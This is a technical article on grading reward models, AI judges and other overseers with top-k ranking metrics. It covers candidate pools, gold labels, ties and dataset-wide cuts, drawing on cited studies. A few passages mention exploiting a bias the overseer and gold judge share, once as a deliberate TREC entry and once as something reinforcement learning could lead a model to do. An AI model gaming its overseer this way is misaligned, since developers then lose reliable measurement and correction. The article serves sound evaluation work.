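# Top-k ranking metrics for scoring AI overseers and reward models

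## Why an overseer's highest-ranked outputs are graded separately

Top-k ranking metrics measure the quality of the few items ranked highest. The best known come from research on search engines, where the items are documents. Developers of AI systems can use the same metrics to grade an overseer, which is whatever scores or compares an AI system's outputs. An overseer can be a reward model, an AI judge, or a person with or without AI help. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. An AI judge is usually a general-purpose language model instructed to rate a response or choose the better of two.

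Overseers make mistakes, and counting those mistakes requires quality labels from a more trustworthy source, called the gold judge. The gold judge might be a panel of experts, a suite of software tests, or a stronger model that is too expensive to run on everything. The evaluator gathers several responses to one prompt (the candidate pool), has the overseer rank them, and compares that ranking with the gold judge's labels.

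The usual way to compare them is pairwise accuracy, the share of all response pairs in the pool that the overseer orders as the gold judge does. Random guessing scores 50%. Pairs are a natural unit because most reward models are trained on them. In the standard recipe, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *RewardBench 2*, people or automatic checks mark one response to a prompt as chosen and another as rejected, and training adjusts the model until it tends to give the chosen response the higher score. Accuracy at ranking chosen responses above rejected ones is still the main yardstick for reward models. But Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that it treats all wrong orderings as equally bad. Whether that matters depends on how the ranking is used.

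### Two uses that act on the top of a ranking

In best-of-n selection, a system draws n responses to a prompt, the overseer scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, solved 77.2% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues, without extra computation at answer time. R&D World describes how the figure rose to 82% when the company sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The gain can't all be attributed to the scoring model, because the tests also helped select the answer.

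Two measures describe how well an overseer picks the best response. Top-1 accuracy is how often the overseer's first choice is the gold judge's best response. Recovery is the overseer's gain over random choice, as a share of the gain that perfect choice would give.

The other use is training. In its simplest form, which Lambert calls rejection sampling, the developer generates many responses, keeps those that a reward model ranks highest, and fine-tunes the model on them alone. Everything below the cut disappears. Reinforcement learning uses all the scores, but unevenly. The model produces responses, the overseer scores them, and each update tends to make responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and the ideal solution of that penalized problem has a simple form:

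new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Because the score is in the exponent, a response near the top of the overseer's ranking gains far more probability than one in the middle, and the order of responses near the bottom hardly matters.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effects of two flawed rewards, one that reverses the order of the best responses and one that reverses the order of the worst. When the best responses were reversed, performance could look acceptable while the model stayed near its starting point, but the win rate collapsed as training moved it further away. A reward that ranked the top 10% of responses correctly but misgraded the rest came close to the best achievable win rate after a moderate amount of training. The calculation assumes that training reaches the ideal solution and that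 the overseer's score depends only on a response's true quality. A real overseer can give two equally good responses different scores, for example because one is longer or sounds more confident.

### Two overseers with the same pairwise accuracy

For example, suppose one prompt has a pool of eight responses, r1 to r8, which the gold judge scores 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Two overseers rank the pool from best to worst.

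| Position | Overseer A's ranking | Gold score | Overseer B's ranking | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r3 | 5 | r1 | 7 |
| 2 | r2 | 6 | r2 | 6 |
| 3 | r1 | 7 | r3 | 5 |
| 4 | r4 | 4 | r4 | 4 |
| 5 | r5 | 3 | r5 | 3 |
| 6 | r6 | 2 | r8 | 0 |
| 7 | r7 | 1 | r7 | 1 |
| 8 | r8 | 0 | r6 | 2 |

Eight responses make 28 pairs. Overseer A reverses the order of the best three responses, r1 to r3, and so gets the three pairs among them wrong. Overseer B does the same with the worst three, r6 to r8. Each orders the other 25 pairs correctly, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 89.3%.

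If we use each one for best-of-n selection over the whole pool, A picks r3, worth 5, and B picks r1, worth 7, the best choice available. A random pick would be worth 3.5 on average, so the largest possible improvement over random is 3.5 points. B recovers all of it, and A recovers 1.5 points, or 43%.

Training produces a similar gap. Suppose the eight responses start out equally likely, and the scores and β are such that training makes each response twice as likely as the one ranked just below it. The average gold score starts at 3.5. A perfect ranking would raise it to 6.03, B's ranking to 6.01, and A's only to 5.28. B's ranking does almost as well as a perfect one because its errors are among responses that training makes very unlikely.

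The example is invented, with one prompt and errors chosen to illustrate the point. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a similar gap in real data. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Across all prompts and responses, its scores correlated with the gold labels at 0.47. Landesberg writes that teams often assume a judge with about this correlation is safe to optimize against. Yet the judge's top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and its recovery was 21.0%.

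Most of that correlation had nothing to do with choosing between responses. Some prompts drew weak answers from every candidate and others drew strong ones, and the judge could tell such prompts apart. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variation in the gold labels and 74% of the variation in the judge's scores. Selection can't use any of it, since the system must choose among answers to the prompt it has. Within prompts, the correlation fell to 0.27. (Tied scores, which a later section takes up, made matters worse.)

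An average can mislead by pooling across prompts or across positions in the ranking. The correlation of 0.47 pools across prompts. Pairwise accuracy avoids much of that problem by comparing only responses to the same prompt, though easy prompts with one obviously better answer can still raise the figure. But pairwise accuracy pools across positions by design, which is why A and B tie.

### Promoting a bad response and missing an excellent one

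An overseer can spoil the top of a ranking by putting a bad response there or by leaving an excellent one out. When only one response gets through, the two errors often happen together, but they can differ greatly in how much value they lose. Suppose one overseer moves r8 to the top of the pool, another drops r1 to the bottom, and each leaves the other seven responses in the right order. Both get seven pairs wrong, for a pairwise accuracy of 75%, but the first chooses r8, which is worth 0, while the second chooses r2, which is worth 6.

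Missing the best response loses little in this pool because the runner-up is nearly as good, but the loss can be larger in other pools. Landesberg gives the case of four responses with gold scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, where an overseer that overlooks the best one loses at least 0.20. Zhang and colleagues stress that a model rarely produces excellent responses by ordinary sampling, which leaves few chances to make up for a miss. A user who receives the runner-up never learns that a better response existed, so complaints won't reveal this error. The evaluator has to look for it with gold labels on responses that the overseer rejected.

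Promotion errors matter more as n grows, because each extra response could be excellent but could also be a bad one that the overseer overrates. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports this in reward models that pick the best of up to 32 attempts at a programming task. Reward models trained on more than about 20,000 examples generally chose better as the number of attempts increased, but those trained on fewer than 5,000 sometimes chose worse. The paper suggests that larger pools contain more attempts unlike the reward model's training data, and that a single wrong attempt with too high a score can displace a correct one.

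In reinforcement learning the two errors work differently again. Shang and colleagues analyzed which responses gain probability during training, using a simplified model with one prompt and exact updates. Scoring a bad response highly is the familiar danger, because training makes the model more likely to produce it. A mistakenly low score usually does little harm if it falls below the average at the start of training, because such a response tends not to gain probability. Losing the very best response does matter, however. Some mistakenly low scores even help. If a mediocre response is much more common than an excellent one, accurate scoring can move the model towards the mediocre response and keep it there for a long time. If the overseer wrongly marks the mediocre response down, training can go straight to the excellent one.

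Grading the top separately makes the most sense for best-of-n selection and for fine-tuning on the highest-ranked responses, because both discard everything else. The case for looking only at the top is weaker for reinforcement learning, which uses scores from throughout the pool. Shum and colleagues found that two reward models with almost the same best-of-n gains could behave very differently when used for training.

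### Metrics borrowed from search engines

Precision at k and normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) both come from the evaluation of search engines, whose users read only the first results. Precision at k is the share of the first k items that are acceptable. It suits web search because, as Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* explains, what matters there is how many good results appear on the first page or first three pages. NDCG adds up the quality of the items, giving less weight to those further down the list, and compares the total with that of a perfect ranking. Järvelin and Kekäläinen, in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, justified this weighting on the grounds that users are less likely to examine documents further down. Eye-tracking studies support this reasoning. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough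 Data as Implicit Feedback*, found that students using Google looked mostly at the first two results and paid much less attention to those below about the sixth. A later experiment with 25 students, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, again found that position influenced what people looked at more than relevance did, although relevance decided what they clicked. The top rank matters even more in best-of-n selection, because the user sees only one output.

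### The order of work

To grade an overseer this way, an evaluator first collects pools of candidate responses, which should resemble those the overseer will face in use, and obtains gold labels for them. The overseer then ranks each pool, under a rule for ties fixed in advance. Next, the evaluator chooses a metric, which should depend on the intended use. If a product shows one answer, A is clearly the worse overseer. If a developer fine-tunes on the top three responses with equal weight, A and B are equally good because they supply the same three. After choosing the metric, the evaluator can work out how many prompts, responses and gold labels it takes to tell two overseers apart. Finally, the evaluator checks the scores against outcomes by running the selection or the training and having the gold judge grade the results.

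## Building the candidate pools and the gold labels

An overseer's score depends on which responses it ranked and on who assigned their gold labels. A poor overseer can score well if the candidate pools are full of obviously bad responses, or if the gold judge makes the same mistakes as the overseer.

### Who writes the candidates

The simplest source of candidate responses is the model the overseer will supervise, run at the settings used in the product or the training run, so that the pool holds mistakes this model really makes. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, drew 32 responses to each prompt from a single model for their PPE benchmark. Some earlier tests instead used a model to put errors into good answers. Frick and colleagues object that this fixes in advance what an error looks like. An overseer could do well on such a test by recognizing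 the inserted errors and still miss natural ones.

Deliberate flaws are useful for studying failures too rare to turn up in ordinary samples. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used both natural and deliberately flawed responses. For the factuality questions, they told models to add subtle errors to some responses, and for the tests of staying on topic, they had models answer a slightly altered prompt. The mathematics questions have only natural responses. Evaluators can use planted errors to test whether an overseer catches a particular fault, but these errors don't belong in pools meant to estimate best-of-n performance, because the evaluator decides how often they occur.

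Planted errors can also be too easy to reject, which raises every score without testing the top of the ranking. Suppose we add eight gibberish responses, each with a gold score of 0, to the pool of eight from the previous section, and every overseer ranks them last. Overseer A still picks r3 over the better r1 and r2, but its pairwise accuracy rises from 89.3% to 96.4% (counting only pairs with different gold scores). Its recovery rises from 43% to 62% because random choice is now much worse. In real pools, Landesberg saw recovery rise from 21.0% to 67.2% after adding deliberately unhelpful responses.

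A rejected candidate can be easy to identify for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 test designs for reward models that grade mathematics. In some designs, people wrote the correct solutions, which skipped steps and averaged 219 tokens (word pieces). Step-by-step solutions written by a model averaged 407, so a reward model could partly separate right from wrong by length.

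The team checked each design against a much more expensive measurement. For 14 reward models, they recorded how far the scores and the actual correctness of the chosen answers drifted apart as best-of-n selection grew to n = 1,024. One design set human solutions against wrong answers from a version of GPT-4 without preference training, and its results explained 3% of the variation in that drift. When GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step and the wrong answers came from a random choice of models, the figure was 82%. Taking the wrong answers from one ordinary model gave 50% or 68%, depending on the model. Setting nine wrong answers against each correct one, instead of a single wrong answer, gave 94%. (These figures are for one of the two models that generated the responses for selection.)

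That is a good argument for variety, but it doesn't settle whether the supervised model should be among the sources. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy on the supervised model's own responses predicted best-of-n results no better than accuracy on another model's responses. The rank correlations were 0.64 for its own responses and 0.68 to 0.70 for another model's. The position of the responses in the gold ranking mattered more. Pairs of a middling and a poor response were the best predictors of best-of-n results, while pairs of an excellent and a middling response were the best predictors of reinforcement learning results. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning pushes the model further up the range of quality than best-of-n does.

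So a pool should cover the whole range, even when the top matters most. However, this evidence comes from an artificial setting in which the gold judge was itself a reward model and the overseers differed from it only in how many training labels the team had randomly flipped. Overseers with systematic biases may behave differently.

### When the pool has few excellent responses

Covering the upper end of the quality range is hard. If 2% of a model's responses to a prompt are excellent, a pool of 16 contains at least one only 28% of the time. A pool of 64 contains one 73% of the time, at four times the labeling cost. If a product also draws 16 responses per prompt, the smaller pool reflects the scarcity its users will face. But the scarcity is a problem when testing an overseer that will be used in training, because a successful run makes excellent responses common, and the overseer must then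 rank responses that the starting model hardly ever wrote.

A stronger model can easily supply excellent responses, but they differ from the supervised model's responses in style and format as well as quality. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on such examples may learn these surface features. A test that uses them has the same weakness, since an overseer can find the best response by recognizing which model wrote it. One precaution is to take several responses of varying quality from the stronger model, so that an overseer can't rank the responses just by identifying their source.

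Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing responses from the same model. They graded with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a response does or doesn't meet. The rubric scores agreed with the gold judge on 66% to 70% of pairs from a weaker model, depending on how the team had refined the rubrics, but on only 40% to 49% of pairs from a stronger model. The paper counts ties as errors, so figures below 50% don't mean the rubrics were worse than guessing. Still, a test made only of the weaker model's responses would have missed how much less accurate the rubrics were on the stronger model's.

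### Pool size and filtering

A pool should hold at least as many responses as the system will choose among, because picking the best of many is harder than comparing two. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested AI judges on the work of research agents, which gather evidence to answer a question. The judges were less accurate at picking the verified answer from among four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with one alternative at a time. Part of that drop comes from chance, since a random guess is right half the time with two candidates and at most 20% of the time with five or more.

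Larger pools also seem to be a good use of a fixed number of labeled responses. Wen and colleagues found that adding responses per prompt generally improved predictions more than adding prompts. The advantage was smaller when they counted the comparisons annotators would need to sort each pool. For best-of-n, it shrank quickly as pools grew, and for reinforcement learning, it was not significant.

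After labeling, many evaluators discard some prompts. If all 32 responses to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, no overseer can choose better than chance, so Frick and colleagues dropped those prompts. Dropping them saves effort but changes what the score describes. Suppose that of 500 prompts, 150 have only right responses, 100 have only wrong ones, and 250 are half right. On the 250 mixed prompts, the overseer chooses a right response 70% of the time, 20 points better than random. Over all 500 prompts, random choice succeeds 55% of the time and the overseer 65%, so users would see a gain of 10 points. Recovery is 40% either way, provided the evaluator averages over prompts before dividing, because the discarded prompts offer no gain.

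Dropping nearly unanimous prompts does more damage. With a few exceptions, Frick and colleagues also removed prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right. In a pool of 32, that excludes prompts with one to three right answers, where a good overseer could help most. If two of the 32 responses are right, a random choice finds one only 6% of the time, while a perfect overseer always does. The rule also excludes prompts where almost every response is right and an overseer could do harm by promoting a rare wrong one.

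Frick and colleagues adopted the rule because, when only a few responses to a multiple-choice question are right, they may be lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning. Where that is a risk, the evaluator can read those few correct responses instead of deleting them.

Filters that depend on the responses also select different prompts for different models. A strong model gets every response right on the easy prompts, so the filter removes them, and the prompts that remain are harder than a weak model's. RewardBench 2 instead gives most prompts one right and three wrong responses, whatever a model's real success rate. Such a test is fine for comparing overseers, but its accuracy doesn't predict how often a product's users will get a right answer.

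The subject of the prompts also matters. When Wen and colleagues applied best-of-n to mathematics, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the results, compared with 0.24 for accuracy on coding prompts. It is safest to sample prompts at random from actual use, keep them all, and report results on the mixed prompts separately.

### Choosing the gold judge

Software is usually the best source of gold labels when it can check the answer. Unit tests and comparisons with a known solution take few resources to run, and style doesn't affect their results. But a program that extracts final answers from free text can misread them, so Malik and colleagues verified every mathematics item by hand. Checking the final answer also doesn't show whether it came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess.

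Most open-ended work needs experts, or a stronger model in their place, to label the responses. How well a model can replace experts varies greatly with the task. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported correlations between AI judges' scores and experts' scores. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The review also distinguishes correlation from agreement on the labels themselves. A model that grades every response one point too high can still rank them perfectly, but if the evaluator uses those grades to decide which responses are acceptable, every overseer's precision at k goes up.

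Requiring two models to agree on a label is a common safeguard. Malik and colleagues, for example, labeled a response accurate or inaccurate only if two models independently gave the same verdict. The remaining labels are probably more reliable, but the procedure removes contested cases, which may be the ones that separate a good overseer from a mediocre one.

The evaluator must also choose between pass/fail and graded labels. Pass/fail labels suit tasks where any correct answer will do, and they are enough for precision at k. Graded labels are needed to show whether an overseer prefers an excellent answer to an adequate one, and the evaluator can convert them to pass/fail later by setting a threshold.

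Long answers that are partly correct are hard to label under both systems. A rubric makes the decision explicit. Zhang and colleagues score an answer by dividing the total weight of the criteria it meets by the total weight of all criteria. Suppose the rubric for a medical question gives weight 3 to the right diagnosis, 3 to recognizing an emergency, and 1 to naming the usual treatment. An answer that omits only the treatment scores 6/7, or 0.86. An answer that misses only the emergency scores 4/7, or 0.57, which could pass a threshold of 0.5. Because averaging lets an answer's merits offset a dangerous error, the instructions should list errors that make a response unacceptable whatever else it contains.

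Rubrics also need enough detail to distinguish between good answers. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the team added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

### When reasonable raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and some from questions that have several good answers. Malik and colleagues give the example of naming a color of the rainbow, which has seven right answers. For such prompts, they check that the overseer scores every right answer above every wrong one, and that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones. A gold judge that had to pick one best response would penalize overseers for preferring a different right answer.

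Other disagreements come from differences between users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) deals with these by making the standard more specific. A reward model picks one of 16 responses, and an AI judge grades the choice against a rubric written for that case. Without such a standard, the evaluator should keep the individual ratings. A response that half the raters score 4 and the other half score 0 has the same average as one that everyone scores 2, but the two carry different risks for a product.

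Repeated ratings also show how well a person would do as the overseer. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) treat one rater's scores as the overseer's and average the other raters' scores to make the gold label. Leaving that rater out of the average is essential because their scores would otherwise be compared partly with themselves.

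High agreement among the raters shows that the gold label is stable, but the overseer may still reward something other than what the raters value. Choi and colleagues tried to predict how much human-rated quality would improve under mild selection pressure. Across summaries, translations and stories, predictions based only on the reliability of the ratings had larger errors than predictions that also accounted for how the overseer's scores related to the human ones.

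The wording of the rating task can change which overseer looks best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The usual method is forced choice, in which a rater must pick one answer, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". The alternative lets the rater mark every answer that could reasonably apply. On the toxicity task, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh, but Mistral Small came first when the team scored the judges against the ratings that allowed several answers. Claude's decisions about which outputs to block were 30% less consistent with the human decisions than Mistral's were.

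Forced choice can record a disagreement between raters who judge a comment the same way, because they settle doubtful cases differently. For example, a person who finds both answers reasonable may choose "not toxic", while a model that also rates both as reasonable may choose "toxic".

The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the fuller human ratings by assuming various rates at which people who gave one answer would also have accepted the other. They took the range of rates from the AI judges, whose rates ran from 10% to 53% on a task about the fluency of summaries. The best forced-choice metric did almost as well as the fuller ratings until the assumed human rate reached 20% to 30%. The toxicity result therefore shows that a reversal is possible, but how often reversals happen with real raters is still unknown.

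The remedies are easy enough to adopt anyway. Evaluators can tell raters in the instructions how to resolve doubtful cases, or offer a "maybe" option with a clear definition. An evaluator who already has forced-choice labels can collect both kinds of rating on a small subset. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with full information.

### Bias shared by the overseer and the gold judge

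Random errors in the gold labels make overseers harder to tell apart, and a later section covers how many extra labels they require. Errors that the gold judge shares with an overseer are more serious, because they raise that overseer's score and more labels don't remove them. For example, if r3 were the longest response in the original pool of eight, and overseer A and the gold judge both overrated length, the gold judge might give r3 a score of 8 instead of 5. Overseer A's first choice, r3, would then look like the best response, and A's recovery would appear to be 100% instead of 43%. Overseer B would still pick r1, the truly best response, but its recovery would appear to fall from 100% to 76%, so the evaluator would choose the wrong overseer.

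In the extreme case, the overseer and the gold judge are the same system. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) gives an example from search. If an evaluator defines the correct documents as the first ten found by BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, BM25 gets a perfect precision at 10. The paper also found that reranking search results with UMBRELA, an AI relevance judge, improved them according to human assessors. Using such a judge for selection is therefore reasonable, as long as a different judge grades the outcome.

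Two systems can share biases without being identical. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) compared human and AI labels on two years of data from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The AI judges were more lenient than people and favored rankers also built on language models. They had trouble detecting small but real differences between systems, which is a problem when all the candidates are good.

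Developers can exploit a shared bias on purpose. Balog and colleagues describe an entry that Clarke and Dietz designed for a TREC competition, which ranked 5th under automatic judging and 28th under human judging. According to *Judging the Judges* (2025), Clarke and Dietz built the entry with the same procedure that the organizers used to produce the automatic labels. Reinforcement learning could also lead a model to exploit such a bias without anyone intending it.

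Using several gold judges reduces some biases. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) found that differences between AI judges were often as large as the differences between the models under test, and that adding prompts or responses didn't average them out. They propose assigning judges to prompts in rotation, which cancels each judge's average harshness or leniency and requires no more judgments than using a single judge. But rotation doesn't remove a bias that the whole panel shares, such as a preference for long answers. The only way to detect a shared bias is to compare the panel's labels with labels from a different kind of source, such as experts or automatic checks.

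### A labeling plan for 500 prompts

Suppose a product draws 16 responses to each prompt and shows one, and its developer wants to compare two AI judges for choosing which to show. The evaluator samples 500 prompts at random from recent use and draws 16 responses to each from the deployed model, for a total of 8,000. Each response gets a grade from 0 to 4 under written definitions, with 3 or more counting as acceptable, so the same labels can be used to compute both precision at k and NDCG. The grading instructions list the errors that make a response unacceptable and explain how to treat ambiguous prompts.

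One rater grades all 16 responses to a prompt, so that a harsh or lenient rater affects the whole pool equally, and raters rotate across prompts. The evaluator hides the overseers' scores from the rater and shuffles the responses. Order can matter for AI raters too. Balog and colleagues cite evidence that the quality of earlier documents in a batch affects an AI judge's labels for later ones.

Labeling all 8,000 responses by hand takes 400 hours at three minutes each. If that is too much, a model unrelated to either overseer can label them all, while three experts each grade the same 50 complete pools. Those pools contain 800 responses, so the experts give 2,400 ratings, which takes 120 hours. They should grade complete pools rather than scattered responses so that their order within each prompt can be compared with the model's. If one overseer scores higher on the model's labels but the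 other scores clearly higher on the experts' labels, the model's labels shouldn't be used to decide the comparison.

The developer could use fewer labels by grading only each overseer's top four responses. This takes 2,000 labels if the two overseers always choose the same four, and 4,000 if they never overlap. With these labels, the developer can calculate precision at 4 and the average grade of the responses each overseer would show to users, which is enough to answer the immediate question.

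It can't reveal an excellent response that both overseers ranked too low. For example, one overseer from the previous section drops r1 to the bottom of the pool and orders the rest correctly, so its top four are r2, r3, r4 and r5. If these are the only labeled responses, the overseer looks perfect, although it has missed the best response and its true recovery is 71%. Computing recovery requires the average and the best grade in the whole pool, and computing NDCG requires the perfect ranking.

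The labels are also harder to reuse. If the developer later considers drawing only four responses, the evaluator can simulate this by taking random sets of four from each pool. But 27% of those sets contain none of a given overseer's top four, so the response that overseer picks may be unlabeled. A third overseer may also favor unlabeled responses, and counting them as bad would penalize it for disagreeing with the first two.

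Labeling three random responses from the twelve outside an overseer's top four gives a fair estimate of the pool's average and requires 1,500 extra labels per overseer. But when the best response is among those twelve, the sample includes it only a quarter of the time.

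## Turning scores into a ranking: prompts, ties and pairwise judges

A reward model can rank a labeled pool by score, but the same score can mean different things on different prompts, and several responses often share the top score. Some AI judges give no scores and only pick the better of two responses. The evaluator has to decide how to handle each case before computing a metric, because the decision can change which overseer scores best.

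### Ranking within each prompt or across all prompts

In best-of-n selection, a response competes only with other responses to the same prompt. The evaluator therefore ranks each prompt's responses separately, computes the metric for each ranking and averages the results over prompts. A developer building a training set may instead put all the responses in one list and use a single score cutoff to keep, for example, the best 30%. Responses to different prompts then compete with each other.

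A dataset-wide cut needs scores that are comparable between prompts. For example, a developer who has two prompts with three responses each and keeps the three highest-scoring responses overall is comparing scores across the two prompts.

| Prompt | Response | Original score | After adding 3 to prompt 2 | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | b | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | c | 4 | 4 | 1 |
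| 2 | d | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | e | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | f | 3 | 6 | 0 |

With the original scores, the developer keeps a, d and b, whose gold scores average 3.33. Adding 3 to every score for prompt 2 doesn't change the order within either prompt, so best-of-3 still picks a and d. But e now outscores b and replaces it in the training set, so the average gold score falls to 2.67.

Reward models can easily have such shifts. The usual training on pairs depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it doesn't determine any constant added to all of that prompt's scores. The constant also cancels out of the reinforcement learning formula in the first section, because it multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor. Pairwise accuracy, top-1 accuracy and recovery don't change either. An overseer can therefore do well on every within-prompt metric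 and still work poorly for a dataset-wide cut.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this with small reward models trained on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned both the differences among a prompt's four responses and the prompt's average rating. A second learned from averages that the researchers had shuffled between prompts, and a third learned only the differences. Each selected the top 30% of 4,492 responses to 1,123 new prompts. The table gives results for the larger of two model sizes, averaged over five training runs.

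| Training | Pairwise accuracy within prompts | Average rating of the selected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct averages | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Shuffled averages | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| No averages | 76.1% | 3.226 |

The version with the highest within-prompt accuracy selected the lowest-rated responses. Random selection would have averaged 2.850, and selection by the human ratings themselves 3.808. The most accurate version achieved 39% of that possible gain, and the version trained on correct averages achieved 52%. Their average ratings differed by 0.118 points (95% confidence interval 0.072 to 0.160), and the difference had the same sign in all five pairs of runs. At the smaller size, too, the version without averages was the more accurate of the two but selected worse responses. Within-prompt accuracy is therefore a bad guide to which model will make the better dataset-wide cut. The differences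 in accuracy were under two percentage points, so the experiment doesn't suggest that better within-prompt ranking does harm.

In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski adjusted the scores of six existing reward models. For each prompt, they generated separate reference responses and subtracted their average score from every candidate's score, which left the rankings within each prompt unchanged. The average rating of the selected 30% fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The original scores evidently held useful information about which prompts had good answers, and the subtraction removed some of it.

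However, a developer may not want to select on that information. A dataset-wide cut keeps more responses to prompts that the model already answers well, and it can leave the training set short of hard prompts. Keeping the best response to each prompt preserves coverage but lets in some poor responses. It is also unclear whether a better-rated selection produces a better model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models on data filtered with the original or the adjusted scores and found no difference between the models. The test could easily have missed a difference, because the AI judges gave the same verdict in both presentation orders on at most 27% of prompts.

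The intended use also determines which prompts belong in the test. A prompt with four equally good responses can't be used to test best-of-n selection, but a dataset-wide cut should keep all four if they are excellent. In a comparison of nine scoring models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that choosing a model by the quality of the set it selected worked better than choosing by within-prompt accuracy. The advantage disappeared when they removed the prompts whose responses all had the same rating.

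Keeping a fixed share of the top-scoring responses is more dependable than keeping every response above a fixed score. For five of the six reward models, a score threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% in a related dataset.

### A judge that ranks prompts better than responses

In Landesberg's study of GPT-5 as a judge, the correlation with the gold labels was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. The four responses to each prompt were fairly similar. Two came from the same Llama model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model.

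Landesberg notes that recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation if quality and scores were both normally distributed and no scores tied. A correlation of 0.27 would then mean a recovery of 27%, six points more than the judge's 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). Ties probably account for part of that gap, and they may also have lowered the correlation.

The dataset also includes a fifth response to each prompt, the deliberately unhelpful one that inflated the judge's recovery in the previous section. Adding it also raised the overall correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the original four responses apart. Excluding ties, the judge correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs that included an unhelpful response and 67.6% of the pairs that didn't.

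Landesberg then compared five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Pairs tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

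All five judges had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. Judges with higher within-prompt correlations generally recovered more, but Claude Sonnet 4 recovered more than GPT-4.1-mini despite a lower within-prompt correlation, so an evaluator should still measure recovery directly.

The gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations depends on the task. On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong labels, only 30% of the variation in the labels was between prompts, and the correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30. The gap was much wider in a small pilot that drew all four candidates from one model, as many products do. In that pilot, GPT-4.1-mini's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with the gold labels, but its recovery was 2.2%. The recovery figure is very imprecise because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

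The main study's gold labels are a more serious limitation. Landesberg took them from an earlier project and treats them as proxies for true quality. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data, with 5,000 Arena prompts and the same five sources of responses. Its labels were scores from GPT-5 instead of human ratings, and they came from the same version of GPT-5 that Landesberg names as the judge. If Landesberg reused those labels, the main study compares one set of GPT-5 scores with another and provides little evidence about human preferences. GPT-5.2's lead over the other four judges could also come partly from its similarity to the gold judge.

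Landesberg and Narayan also scored each response only once, at a setting that makes GPT-5's output partly random. The highest of four labels may therefore belong to a response that scored well by chance instead of the best one. This exaggerates the gain from perfect choice and makes every judge's recovery look lower than it is.

Such scores can still be used to compare whole systems on the same prompts, where errors on individual prompts tend to average out. Landesberg and Narayan found that raw scores from GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper judge, ordered 90.9% of pairs of systems correctly. Four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful system, which made the task easier.

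### Tied scores

GPT-5 could give any whole number from 0 to 100 as a score, but it used only about 20 values. About 67% of the pairs in Landesberg's main study tied, compared with 16% in the gold labels. On 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score, so the final choice among them was usually random.

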